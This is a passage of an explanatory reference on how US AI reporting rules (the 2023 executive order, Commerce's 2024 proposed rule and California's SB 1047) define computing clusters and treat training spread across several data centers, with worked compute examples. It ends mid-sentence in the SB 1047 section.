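# How AI reporting rules define a computing cluster, and how the definitions handle training split across sites

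## What the rules count, and why some of them count clusters

Companies train the most capable AI models by running very large amounts of text and other data through a program, on thousands of specialized chips at once, for weeks or months. The program's internal numbers, called parameters, change slightly with each pass until its output becomes useful. Since 2023, governments have written reporting rules, which are laws, orders or regulations that require someone to tell a government about AI hardware or an AI model. Some of these rules, mainly the EU's AI Act, require a report when the calculations used to train a model pass a set total. Others require a report about a computing cluster, a connected set of machines above a stated capacity, whether or not anyone has trained anything on it.

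Three American texts defined a computing cluster: President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI (Executive Order 14110), the rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to carry out the order, and California's 2024 bill SB 1047. None is in force today. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had made its rule final. A new drafter would probably still start from their wording. All three define a cluster partly by the links between its machines, and the 2023 order also requires the machines to be in a single data center. Meanwhile, companies have begun to train single models across several sites.

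### Operations and capacity

The rules use two quantities that are easy to confuse, training compute and capacity. Both are measured in operations. An operation, often written FLOP for "floating-point operation", is one calculation, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and capacity is the number of operations a machine can perform each second. The two relate as distance does to speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a capacity of 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. In a week it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A single A100 therefore reaches a total of 10^20 operations in under four days, whereas a capacity of 10^20 operations per second requires about 100,000 of the newer H100 chips, which each perform about 10^15 operations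 per second.

One formula joins the two quantities. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research center, give it in this form:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × time

Chips usually run at 20 to 60 percent of peak, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, which together have a capacity of about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second. The training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a total calculated by a different method, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. By the formula, the run would take about 67 days with chips at 40 percent of peak. Most large runs last two to four months.

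A cluster test drops the last two terms and keeps only the number of chips times their peak speed. This is the cluster's theoretical maximum capacity, and an owner can calculate it from a purchase order and a data sheet before switching anything on. Peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Because 8-bit arithmetic typically runs about twice as fast as 16-bit, the same cluster can have two different capacities.

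Newer proposals still use both quantities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and their verification. Of the four that set numerical thresholds, all limit total training operations and three also limit hardware. The hardware thresholds for licensing or monitoring range from 16 H100s to 10^18 operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s. Even the higher figure is a hundredth of the 10^20 operations per second in the 2023 order.

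### Why the chips have stood in one building

Nobody trains a large model on one chip, because a single H100 at 40 percent of peak would need about 3,000 years to perform Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Engineers divide the work instead. In the simplest method, data parallelism, they load a copy of the model onto each of many groups of chips and give each group a different slice of the training data. Each group computes how its slice would change the parameters. The groups then exchange these changes, average them and apply the average to every copy, so that all the copies match again before the next slice. That cycle is one step, and a run consists of many thousands of steps. Since a copy of a large model does not fit on one chip, engineers also split each copy across chips, and chips that share a layer have to swap results many times within each step.

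All this traffic needs very fast links, and link speed falls steeply with distance. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives typical speeds: over 500 gigabytes (4,000 gigabits) per second between chips in the same server, over 200 gigabits per second between servers in a cluster, and sometimes only hundreds of megabits per second between distant sites. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 1,600 gigabits. A 200-gigabit-per-second link carries it in eight seconds, but a 500-megabit-per-second link needs nearly an hour at every step, and the chips do little in the meantime. Real systems run many links in parallel, which shortens both times, but each of the slower links still takes 400 times as long to carry the same data.

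Chips are the expensive part of a cluster and earn nothing while idle, so companies put them in one building and paid for specialized networking to connect them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, write that large language models have normally been trained in a single large data center of tightly linked chips. They also note that Google trained Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data center, and that newer low-communication methods let sites exchange updates only occasionally.

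### Hardware, model or customer

A government can learn about frontier training by requiring reports on the hardware someone holds, the model someone trains, or the customer who rents the machines. The choice determines who has to report and how early the government finds out.

Rules that count hardware give the earliest notice. Under the 2023 order, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total capacity. Commerce's proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), would have required quarterly reports that included activity planned for the following six months, so officials could have learned of a cluster before its owner had finished acquiring it. Inspectors could also have visited the cluster, because it has a physical address.

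Such a report gives little information about how the cluster is used, though. A cluster can train a new model or answer questions from people using an existing one, and Heim and Koessler point out that a cluster threshold concerns only possession of infrastructure. Ownership is also a weak guide to use. Sastry, Heim and colleagues write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most AI development happens on rented chips, and the registered owner of a cluster may not be training anything.

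A model trigger is closer to what governments worry about, but it works later. Erben and colleagues describe what a developer knows at each stage. Three to twelve months before training, while planning its infrastructure, it knows the most computing it could have and the model's approximate size. One to three months before, it has a design and a rough training plan. It can estimate the total computing with confidence only in the last two weeks or so before training, once it has committed the machines. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the EU at this point. The exact figure is known only when training ends, typically two to six months after it starts.

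Until a developer reports, nobody in government has that figure. Sastry and colleagues write that before the 2023 order the US government typically learned of advanced new models when companies announced them to the public. Even after a developer reports, officials have to take the number largely on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews the existing regimes, including the EU's, and finds that none has an independent technical way to check that a reported total is accurate or that developers have disclosed all their relevant runs. Heim and Koessler are more hopeful. They argue that outsiders such as cloud providers could verify training compute, and count this among its strengths. Their argument is good when a developer rents from an independent company, but much weaker when the developer and the cloud provider are the same company, as they are at Google.

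*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argues that the customer trigger is practical because cloud providers bill chips by the hour. A provider can therefore add up a customer's operations from its own records, and in many cases it knows the planned amount when the customer signs the contract. The 2023 order took up a version of the idea, directing Commerce to propose that US cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models. But billing records show only how much compute a customer could have used for training, which Erben and colleagues treat as an upper bound on any one run. They also cover only one provider's share, so if a customer rents from two companies, neither has the total.

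A newer kind of trigger does not use compute. The law firm Freshfields reports that the US executive order of June 2026 uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to identify "covered frontier models". Officials can run such a test only on a model that already exists, so this trigger gives later warning than the others.

### Why a cluster could stand in for a frontier model

Several witnesses before Congress in 2023 wanted early warning. In April, Jason Matheny, the president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, urged the Senate Armed Services Committee to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry, to make companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models. In June, Matheny suggested example thresholds to a House committee of more than 1,000 AI chips for a cluster and more than 10^26 operations for a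 run. In September, another RAND witness, Jeff Alstott, put large clusters "that could be used to train powerful AIs" first among six recommendations to the Senate. The October order relied on the same Act and adopted the same 10^26 threshold for models. Its cluster threshold, about 100,000 H100s, was roughly a hundred times Matheny's. Commerce later explained that it asked about hardware because the government needed to know which companies "have the computing hardware necessary to develop" such models, as well as which were already developing them.

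The case for monitoring chips rests largely on the fact that they are physical. Anyone can easily copy data, algorithms or a trained model, which leaves officials little to count. Sastry and colleagues note that governments can detect and measure chips, that owners can keep others from using them, and that a handful of companies make nearly all of the advanced ones. Large clusters are also hard to hide. By their calculation, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage or cooling. At that rate, 100,000 would draw more than 125 megawatts, and they cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the world had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. A regulator looking for clusters of the size in the order therefore had few sites to check.

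The order's two thresholds also roughly correspond. By the formula, a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40 percent of peak, performs 10^26 operations in 29 days. At 20 percent it needs 58 days, which is still no longer than an ordinary training run. Anyone with such a cluster could therefore train a reportable model in one ordinary run, and a government that knew about the cluster would know who could train such a model before one existed. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations.

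A cluster well below the reporting threshold could still train a model that had to be reported. A developer willing to train for four months at 40 percent of peak needs only about 24,000 H100s to reach 10^26 operations, a quarter of the capacity at which the order required a cluster report. The cluster threshold, taken alone, identified companies that could train a frontier model quickly, but not smaller companies willing to take longer.

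The rules' numbers rested on the assumption that anyone training a frontier model must own or rent a large, fast cluster in one place. A frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips that exchange results at every step, and links fast enough for that were found mainly inside data centers. Researchers' definitions also reflect this assumption, but to different degrees. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counts a system only if it stands "on a contiguous campus". Sastry and colleagues call any amount of compute a cluster if it can be viewed as a single system, even when its parts are far apart. They explain that such systems usually sit together because of communication overhead, and warn that clusters would become harder to detect if training across many data centers became practical. The rest of this reference tests whether a fast cluster in one place still identifies those able to train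 a frontier model, taking one definition and one kind of site at a time.

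## Applying the 2023 US executive order's definition to a site

Section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) requires reporting, and section 4.2(b) sets the size at which the requirement starts. President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. An interim definition was to apply until Commerce did so. Commerce never finalized a replacement, so the interim definition is the only one of the three American cluster tests that ever had legal force.

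Under it, a cluster is reportable when it has a set of machines that

- are "physically co-located in a single datacenter",
- are "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" (gigabits per second), and
- have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI".

A set of machines has to meet every condition in the definition. The running example here is an invented company with three sites, each in a different city. Each site is one building with 40,000 H100s, and 400 Gbit/s links connect the servers inside it. The company wants to train one model on all 120,000 chips.

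### What a holder had to report

Section 4.2(a)(ii) requires companies, individuals and other organizations that acquire, develop or possess "a potential large-scale computing cluster" to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

Model developers have to report much more than cluster holders. Section 4.2(a)(i) concerns "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company developing one has to report its training plans, its protections against theft, who holds the finished parameters, and the results of safety tests. A cluster holder does not have to report who rents the machines or which other sites they connect to. So even if one of the three example sites were reportable, Commerce could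 learn only from the model developer's report that the company was using two more sites for the same model.

Two words in the reporting duty, "potential" and "possess", are ambiguous. "Potential" could refer to a cluster that someone is still building, or to machines that would become a large cluster if someone connected them. The first reading fits better with "acquire" and "develop", and it would not require a distributor to report a warehouse full of boxed chips. "Possess" is harder to apply, because a rented cluster often involves a landlord who owns the building, a cloud provider that owns the chips, and a customer with exclusive use of them for a year or more. The cloud provider clearly possesses the cluster, the landlord probably does not, and the customer could argue either way. Nothing in that section of the order prevents two of them from owing a report on the same machines. The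 White House also did not specify whether an American company has to report a cluster it holds abroad.

### A single datacenter

Racks in one building under one operator are plainly "co-located in a single datacenter". The order gives little guidance on other arrangements, because Section 3 defines 33 terms but not "datacenter", "cluster" or "machine".

The gap matters most for a campus. Suppose the example company had put its three buildings side by side, with fast links between them. It would have one cluster of 120,000 H100s if the whole campus counts as the datacenter, or three clusters of 40,000 if each building does. People in the industry use "datacenter" both ways, and the order has no equivalent of the "contiguous campus" condition that some researchers use. In the original example, the buildings are in different cities, so they are not a "single datacenter" on any ordinary reading.

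US export controls contain a more exact test of location. Since October 2022 they have defined a "supercomputer" as a computing system with at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, notes that with racks 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high, this volume corresponds to 6,400 square feet of floor space, which is room for 400 racks. The space may include empty floor between racks, and adjacent stories if the system occupies more than one. An inspector can apply this test with a floor plan and a data sheet, without deciding what counts as a datacenter.

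The bureau also specifies the numerical precision of the operations, which the White House did not. By NVIDIA's figures, an H100 performs 34 trillion operations per second in 64-bit and 67 trillion in 32-bit. About 3,000 H100s make a supercomputer at either precision, so one eight-chip server in each of the 400 racks is enough. Every site in the example therefore contains a supercomputer for export purposes, although possibly none is a reportable cluster.

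A drafter could borrow the export definition's method, but not its numbers. Developers train most large models in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so the 64-bit and 32-bit figures are a poor measure of a cluster's capacity for AI. The volume is also too small for a cluster at the order's threshold. Fitting 100,000 H100s into 400 racks would take 250 per rack, and at 700 watts per chip each rack would draw 175 kilowatts for the chips alone. The export definition also sets no link speed and relies on the word "system", which the regulations define as any combination of equipment that operates together to perform a function. For separate sites the result is the same as under the order, because three buildings in three cities cannot fit into one space of 41,600 cubic feet.

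### Transitively connected, at over 100 Gbit/s

The order's definition requires machines to be "transitively" connected, which means that servers A and C belong to the same set if both connect to B. If the order required a direct link between every pair of machines, no large cluster would qualify, because servers in a data center rarely have cables running directly to one another. They connect through switches, and a large cluster has several layers of these. To apply the definition, a reviewer therefore has to count a path through a switch as a connection, whether or not a switch is a "machine".

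The natural reading is that every link along the path between two machines must exceed 100 Gbit/s. If a building holds two halls of 60,000 H100s each, connected only by a 40 Gbit/s link, the halls are two separate sets. Each has a capacity of 6 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and neither is reportable on that measure. If the only connection is instead a single 400 Gbit/s link, the halls are one set with a capacity of 1.2 × 10^20, and the owner has to report it. That link would need four seconds at every training step to carry a full set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters, while each hall would have thousands of equally fast links inside it. The condition depends only on whether a fast enough path exists, not on how much data can cross between the halls.

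Clusters built for training easily meet the requirement for networking of over 100 Gbit/s, because links between their servers typically run at over 200 Gbit/s. The requirement is hard to apply mainly to older or unusual equipment, because the order does not specify whether the speed is that of one cable or the total for one server. A server with four connections of 50 Gbit/s each fails if the reviewer looks at each cable and passes if the reviewer adds them up. A link of exactly 100 Gbit/s, a common speed for network equipment, does not count because the speed must be over 100. A reviewer should also check the units, because data sheets often give speeds in gigabytes per second, and 100 gigabits is only 12.5 gigabytes.

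"Data center networking" could mean a kind of equipment or the network inside a data center. A long-distance fiber link that matched the protocols and speed of a data center's internal network might qualify under the first reading but could not under the second. The choice makes no difference under the 2023 order, which requires the machines to be in a single datacenter anyway. It matters under a definition without that condition, such as the one Commerce proposed in 2024, which also raised the speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s.

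### 10^20 operations per second, in which arithmetic?

Whether the site meets the remaining condition depends on which line of the data sheet a reviewer uses. NVIDIA lists the server version of the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958 trillion in 8-bit, and marks both with an asterisk. According to an earlier copy of the sheet, NVIDIA (2024), the asterisk means the figures are "with sparsity" and are half as large without it. The sparsity feature lets the chip skip multiplications by zero, which doubles its speed only when half the numbers in each small block are zeros. This is more often practical when running a finished model than when training one.

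The table below uses rounded figures.

| Figure used | One H100, per second | One site (40,000) | Three sites (120,000) | H100s needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 10^15 | 4 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 100,000 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 2 × 10^15 | 8 × 10^19 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 50,000 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 2 × 10^15 | 8 × 10^19 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 50,000 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 4 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 4.8 × 10^20 | 25,000 |

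A single example site is reportable only in the last row. This would also be true with the plug-in card version of the H100, which fits ordinary servers and runs at about three quarters of these speeds. With the cards, a site would have a capacity of about 3 × 10^19 operations per second in the first row and 1.2 × 10^20 in the last.

The order does not specify which row to use. Section 3 defines integer and floating-point operations without mentioning the number of bits. The phrase "theoretical maximum" supports using the highest figure, since a manufacturer's peak speed with sparsity is literally a theoretical maximum. "Integer or floating-point" supports using the 8-bit rows, because the H100's 8-bit integer speed is as high as its 8-bit floating-point speed. "For training AI" instead supports using the arithmetic that developers use in training. In 2023 that was mostly 16-bit, though some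 developers, including DeepSeek, have since trained large models mainly in 8-bit.

The order should probably be read as excluding sparsity, because otherwise "for training AI" would add nothing. Commerce seems to have seen the problem, since its proposal in the Federal Register added the words "without sparsity". It remains unclear whether to count 16-bit or 8-bit operations. The example site falls short either way, but the choice determines whether a datacenter with between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s meets the threshold. A company with 60,000 H100s in one datacenter has 6 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit and 1.2 × 10^20 at 8-bit, and a cautious lawyer would advise it to report.

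Section 3 counts "any mathematical operation or assignment", where an assignment means storing a value. Chip makers count only multiplications and additions, so a strict reading could give a higher number than any data sheet does. The maker's figure is the only practical one to use.

### Three sites, judged one by one

In 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the example company's 120,000 chips have a total capacity of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, which is above the threshold. But the order applies its capacity test to machines in a single datacenter, and each of the three sites has only 4 × 10^19. The company therefore has nothing to report as a cluster holder, however fast the links between the cities are.

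The order's capacity threshold of 10^20 operations per second most naturally applies to the machines in a single datacenter, because "co-located", "connected" and "having" are parallel and all seem to describe the "set of machines". The duty to report the "location" of each cluster also implies that a cluster is in one place. One could argue, though it strains the grammar, that "having" refers to the whole cluster. A cluster spread over three cities would then qualify if part of it stood in one datacenter and the whole met the threshold. A drafter who copies the sentence should reword it to rule out this reading.

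### How long a run takes

A cluster with a capacity of exactly 10^20 operations per second, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for a model. The next table gives the time at full speed and at 40 percent of full speed. Capacities are for 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity. The times in the last row are calculated as if the links between the cities caused no delay.

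| Machines | Capacity per second | Days to 10^26 at full speed | Days at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10^19 | 116 | 289 |
| 40,000 (one site) | 4 × 10^19 | 29 | 72 |
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 11.6 | 29 |
| 120,000 (three sites) | 1.2 × 10^20 | 9.6 | 24 |

At 40 percent, one site takes about 72 days, an ordinary length for a large run. Using all three sites cuts the time to 24 days. The company doesn't have to report a cluster in either case.

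A company with no reportable cluster would still have to report the model, because section 4.2(b)(i) covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, wherever the machines are. The government might learn of the model in advance, since section 4.2(a)(i) extends to planned training and to companies "demonstrating an intent" to develop such models. But that notice would rest on the company's own forecast of its operations, with no hardware report to support it. The drafting is also awkward because the duty covers planned training, while the interim threshold describes a model that "was trained" with a given amount of computing. A company halfway through a run could question whether it had crossed the threshold.

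A cluster far too small to report can train a biological model that must be reported. The order sets a lower model-reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A cluster at the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second could perform that many in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, at peak speed. About 32 H100s, or four servers, could do it in three months at 40 percent of peak.

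The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, pointed out both mismatches in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), a response to Commerce's 2024 proposal. The institute used the order's definition when it recommended a registry of large collections of chips, but noted in a footnote that a cluster at the order's threshold could train a reportable model in 11 days. It suggested that 10^19 operations per second might fit better, since that is, to the nearest power of ten, the capacity needed to reach 10^26 operations in one quarter.

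A cluster with a capacity of 10^19 operations per second would take 116 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, which is close to a quarter. At 40 percent of peak it would take more than nine months, much longer than an ordinary run. Reaching 10^26 in 90 days at 40 percent requires about 3.2 × 10^19, or 32,000 H100s. The institute's figure is therefore somewhat low as a match for the model threshold, though it was given only to the nearest power of ten, and a regulator who wants early warning may prefer a low figure. It would also settle the argument about arithmetic in the example, because each site exceeds 10^19 in every row of the earlier table. The owner would report each site separately, and Commerce would see three clusters under one name.

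More companies would have to report if the threshold were ten times lower. In September 2024 the Commerce Department estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds of 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. It gave no estimate for the lower threshold.

### Foreign customers of cloud providers

For most purposes, meeting either the order's model threshold or its cluster threshold is enough to require a report. The "and" between the model and the cluster in Section 4.2(b) joins two separate things that people have to report.

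Section 4.2(c), on foreign customers of American cloud providers, works differently. It covers large models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", and Commerce was to decide which models those were. Until it did, the presumption in section 4.2(c)(iii) covered any model that required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the same three conditions as in 4.2(b). A model had to meet both the operations threshold and the cluster conditions to fall under the presumption.

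Suppose a foreign company rents two of the example sites from an American cloud provider and trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. At 40 percent of peak, the 80,000 chips need about 54 days. The model is over the threshold in section 4.2(b) wherever the chips are. It does not count under section 4.2(c)(iii), because neither site has 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. It would count if the customer trained it in one building with 100,000 H100s, but not if the customer used 40,000 in one building for 108 days. Section 4.2(c)(iii) requires both the total operations and a cluster with 10^20 operations per second, so it excludes customers who train for longer on a smaller cluster as well as those who use several sites. If two sites each passed 10^20 on their own, a run across both would be harder to classify, since the presumption refers to "a" computing cluster.

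The White House may have added the hardware condition to help providers, who always know what hardware they have rented out. The condition narrows the presumption to the largest datacenters.

The Commerce Department did not carry the executive order's cluster definition into the rule it proposed on January 29, 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) defined the covered models by what they could do, such as finding software vulnerabilities or automating attacks, and left the technical conditions to later interpretive rules. Its preamble mentions one possible condition, the amount of computing used in pre-training, the main stage of training on large amounts of data. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the regulatory text, whose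 definitions don't mention datacenters, link speed or cluster capacity. The text defines a "training run" as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which would not have excluded a run split across two sites.

The proposed report would not have shown that there were two sites, though, because providers would not have had to give the location of the machines. They would have filed within 15 days of a covered transaction, or of learning of one. The report would have included the customer's identity and payment details, the location from which the training request originated, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the main type of AI chip and some cybersecurity information.

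One of the rule's examples uses "co-located" to mean something other than "in the same place". In it, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on equipment "co-located in a facility owned by Corporation C". In the data center business, co-location often means keeping one's own machines in someone else's building. The company that does the training has to report in this example, not the owner of the building. A drafter who uses "co-located" to mean "in the same place" should define it.

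Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Commerce in April 2024 that it had not yet defined a "large" model. They recommended a threshold of total computing as imperfect but probably the best option (Feldgoise and Dohmen 2024). They also warned that developers can spread training over several datacenters, or several cloud providers, so that no single provider's share passes the threshold. A threshold that counts operations wherever they take place handles the first case if one provider runs all the sites, but it does not handle the second. If three providers each run one example site and divide a model of 1.5 × 10^26 operations equally, each sees only 5 × 10^25.

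The rule's "knowledge" standard would have helped a little. It includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and Commerce could infer it from a provider's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A provider with only a third of the chips would have had to report the project if its customer had described all of it, but not if it had no reason to suspect that the customer was using chips elsewhere.

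Because no final rule followed, cloud providers never had to report anyone under the presumption in section 4.2(c)(iii). AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal when it collected the text in March 2025.

### From the survey to the revocation

The reporting duties in section 4.2(a) took effect in a limited way. The order gave Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to require the reports. Commerce later explained in the Federal Register that it had sent a mandatory survey on January 26 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The White House announced in January that Commerce had begun to require companies to report on their most powerful models and large clusters. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) concluded that the announcement appeared to refer to this survey.

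Commerce chose which companies to survey based on their models, although section 4.2(a)(ii) also covers cluster owners that develop no models. A company that only rented out machines could therefore have had a reportable cluster without receiving a survey. Commerce treats the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone reported a cluster or which line of the data sheet they used.

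President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, along with dozens of others, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He also told officials to review everything done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. In a letter to the Speaker of the House that March, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he confirmed the revocation and said that the older national emergency over foreign cyberattacks remained in effect.

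The revocation removed only part of the cloud rule's legal basis. The requirement to report the training of large models rested on the revoked order, but the requirement that providers verify the identity of foreign customers comes mainly from Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which is not on Trump's list of revoked orders.

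## Applying the 2024 rewrites: the federal proposed rule and California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024, and the Commerce Department published its proposed rule, a new section 702.7 of its industrial survey regulations, that September. Both texts reworked the order's cluster definition, keeping the phrase "data center networking" but dropping the words "physically co-located in a single datacenter". Anyone applying either text to a company with several sites therefore has to decide whether a fast link between the sites joins their machines into one cluster, a question that did not arise under the order.

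| Text | Place | Link speed | Capacity, operations per second | Precision and sparsity | Who must act | Legal fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | over 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 | neither specified | anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a cluster | in force from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
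| Commerce's proposed rule, September 2024 | no condition | over 300 Gbit/s | more than 10^20 | without sparsity; precision not specified | US persons who acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster, or plan to within six months | Commerce never finalized it |
| SB 1047, late version | no condition | over 100 Gbit/s | at least 10^20 | neither specified | operators of a cluster, when a customer uses enough computing to train a covered model | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |

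### One site under the federal rule

Under the order, a site with 40,000 H100s passed 10^20 operations per second only if a reviewer used the 8-bit figure with sparsity. Commerce's proposed rule measures performance "without sparsity", so the example company would not have had to report any single site.

Commerce did not name a precision, however, so a datacenter with roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s still meets the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic but not in 16-bit. Each chip's 16-bit capacity is 989.5 trillion operations per second, half of NVIDIA's 8-bit figure of 1,979 trillion. A building with exactly 100,000 H100s therefore has a 16-bit capacity of 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, just short of the threshold, and would need about 101,100 chips to meet it.

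Commerce also added a note that one multiply-accumulate, the calculation D = A × B + C, counts as two operations. Training consists mostly of these calculations, and chip makers already count them as two, so a reviewer can use the data sheet figures unchanged. Counting each as one would halve every figure, and a cluster would then need about 200,000 H100s to pass the threshold. The note also applies to the rule's model threshold, where the same miscount would record a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations as 7.5 × 10^25, below the reporting line. Commerce left out the order's definition of an operation, which had included storing a value.

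The proposal's higher minimum link speed makes the rule narrower. Network equipment usually comes in speeds of 100, 200, 400 or 800 Gbit/s, so "over 300" in practice means 400 or more. For example, a building might have two halls of 60,000 H100s each, joined by a 200 Gbit/s link. Under the order, the halls count as one set of machines with a capacity of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the owner has to report it. Under the proposal, the link is too slow to count, so the halls are two separate sets of 6 × 10^19 each, and the owner doesn't have to report either.

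Few real clusters would have escaped this way. A cluster of older chips on a 200 Gbit/s network would need about 320,000 Nvidia A100s to reach 10^20, and owners of newer chips tend to buy faster networks. The higher speed matters more for how a reviewer measures a link. A server with eight 200 Gbit/s connections passes the order's test whether the reviewer counts one connection or adds up all eight. It passes the proposed test only if the reviewer adds them up, and Commerce did not specify which method to use. Commerce gave no reason in the preamble for raising the speed or dropping the co-location condition.

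### Who would have notified Commerce, and when

The proposal in the Federal Register applies to "covered U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organizations formed under American law, "including foreign branches". An American company would therefore have had to report a cluster that it held through a branch abroad, a point the order left open. The definition does not clearly cover a subsidiary formed under foreign law, which is a separate organization.

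Notifications would be due by email on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, and each would cover the following six months. If the example company decided in February to put 110,000 H100s in one new building, with delivery expected in September, it would first report the cluster in the notification due on April 15, which covers plans up to October 15. Commerce would learn of the cluster about five months before the chips arrived. It would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. Once the company had nothing new to report, it would have to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

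The topics Commerce listed for these questions all concern models: training activities, the ownership and protection of finished parameters, safety tests, and other information on safety and national security. The list does not include a cluster's location or capacity, although the order required reports on both. Commerce could still have asked about them, because the list was not exhaustive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that supported the rule, urged it to do so in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024).

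The treatment of existing clusters is less clear. The order covered anyone who "possesses" a cluster, but Commerce's regulation covers the events of "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Read literally, the regulation would never require a report from a company that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect, unless the company expanded it. In the preamble, however, Commerce wrote that companies that "have developed" large clusters would have to file, and keep filing for as long as they met the requirements.

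CCIA, a trade group for computer and internet companies, found it unclear what owners had to do about a previously reported cluster and asked that they be allowed simply to affirm that it was still running. SIIA (2024), a trade group for software and information companies, asked whether clusters in continuous use needed ongoing reports, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked much the same. The regulation and its preamble point to different answers.

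Most of their comments were about the burden of reporting. The Commerce Department estimated that the survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. Divided equally among 15, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work. All three groups considered this too low, though none offered its own figure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said a report would need people from computing infrastructure, model evaluation and legal teams, and from the business teams that forecast customers' demand for computing. It called 333 hours the maximum per company, which is wrong because the same total divided among only five companies would be 1,000 hours each. CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted them once a year.

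The main advantage of a cluster test is early notice, and an annual report with the same six-month horizon would have weakened it. If the only report were due each January, the example company's cluster would already have been running for four months when Commerce first learned of it. A drafter who accepts annual reports should lengthen the planning horizon to a year or require a separate notice of new clusters.

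CCIA and SIIA asked Commerce to make companies measure compute the same way. They recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, for calculating the operations used to train a model. These principles help with the rule's 10^26 threshold but give little guidance on a cluster, whose capacity comes from a data sheet. None of the three groups asked Commerce which precision to use for a cluster or what "data center networking" meant.

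### Cloud customers under SB 1047

California's bill used a cluster test for a different purpose. It would have required operators of large clusters to check customers who might be training a very large model, and to keep records that the Attorney General could request. It would not have required anyone to tell the state that a cluster existed.

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces a late version. Its definition of a computing cluster keeps the order's transitive connection by "data center networking" and its speed of over 100 Gbit/s. The machines need a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, and the cluster has to be one that "can be used for training artificial intelligence". When a customer uses computing that would be sufficient to train a "covered model", the operator has to have written procedures to:

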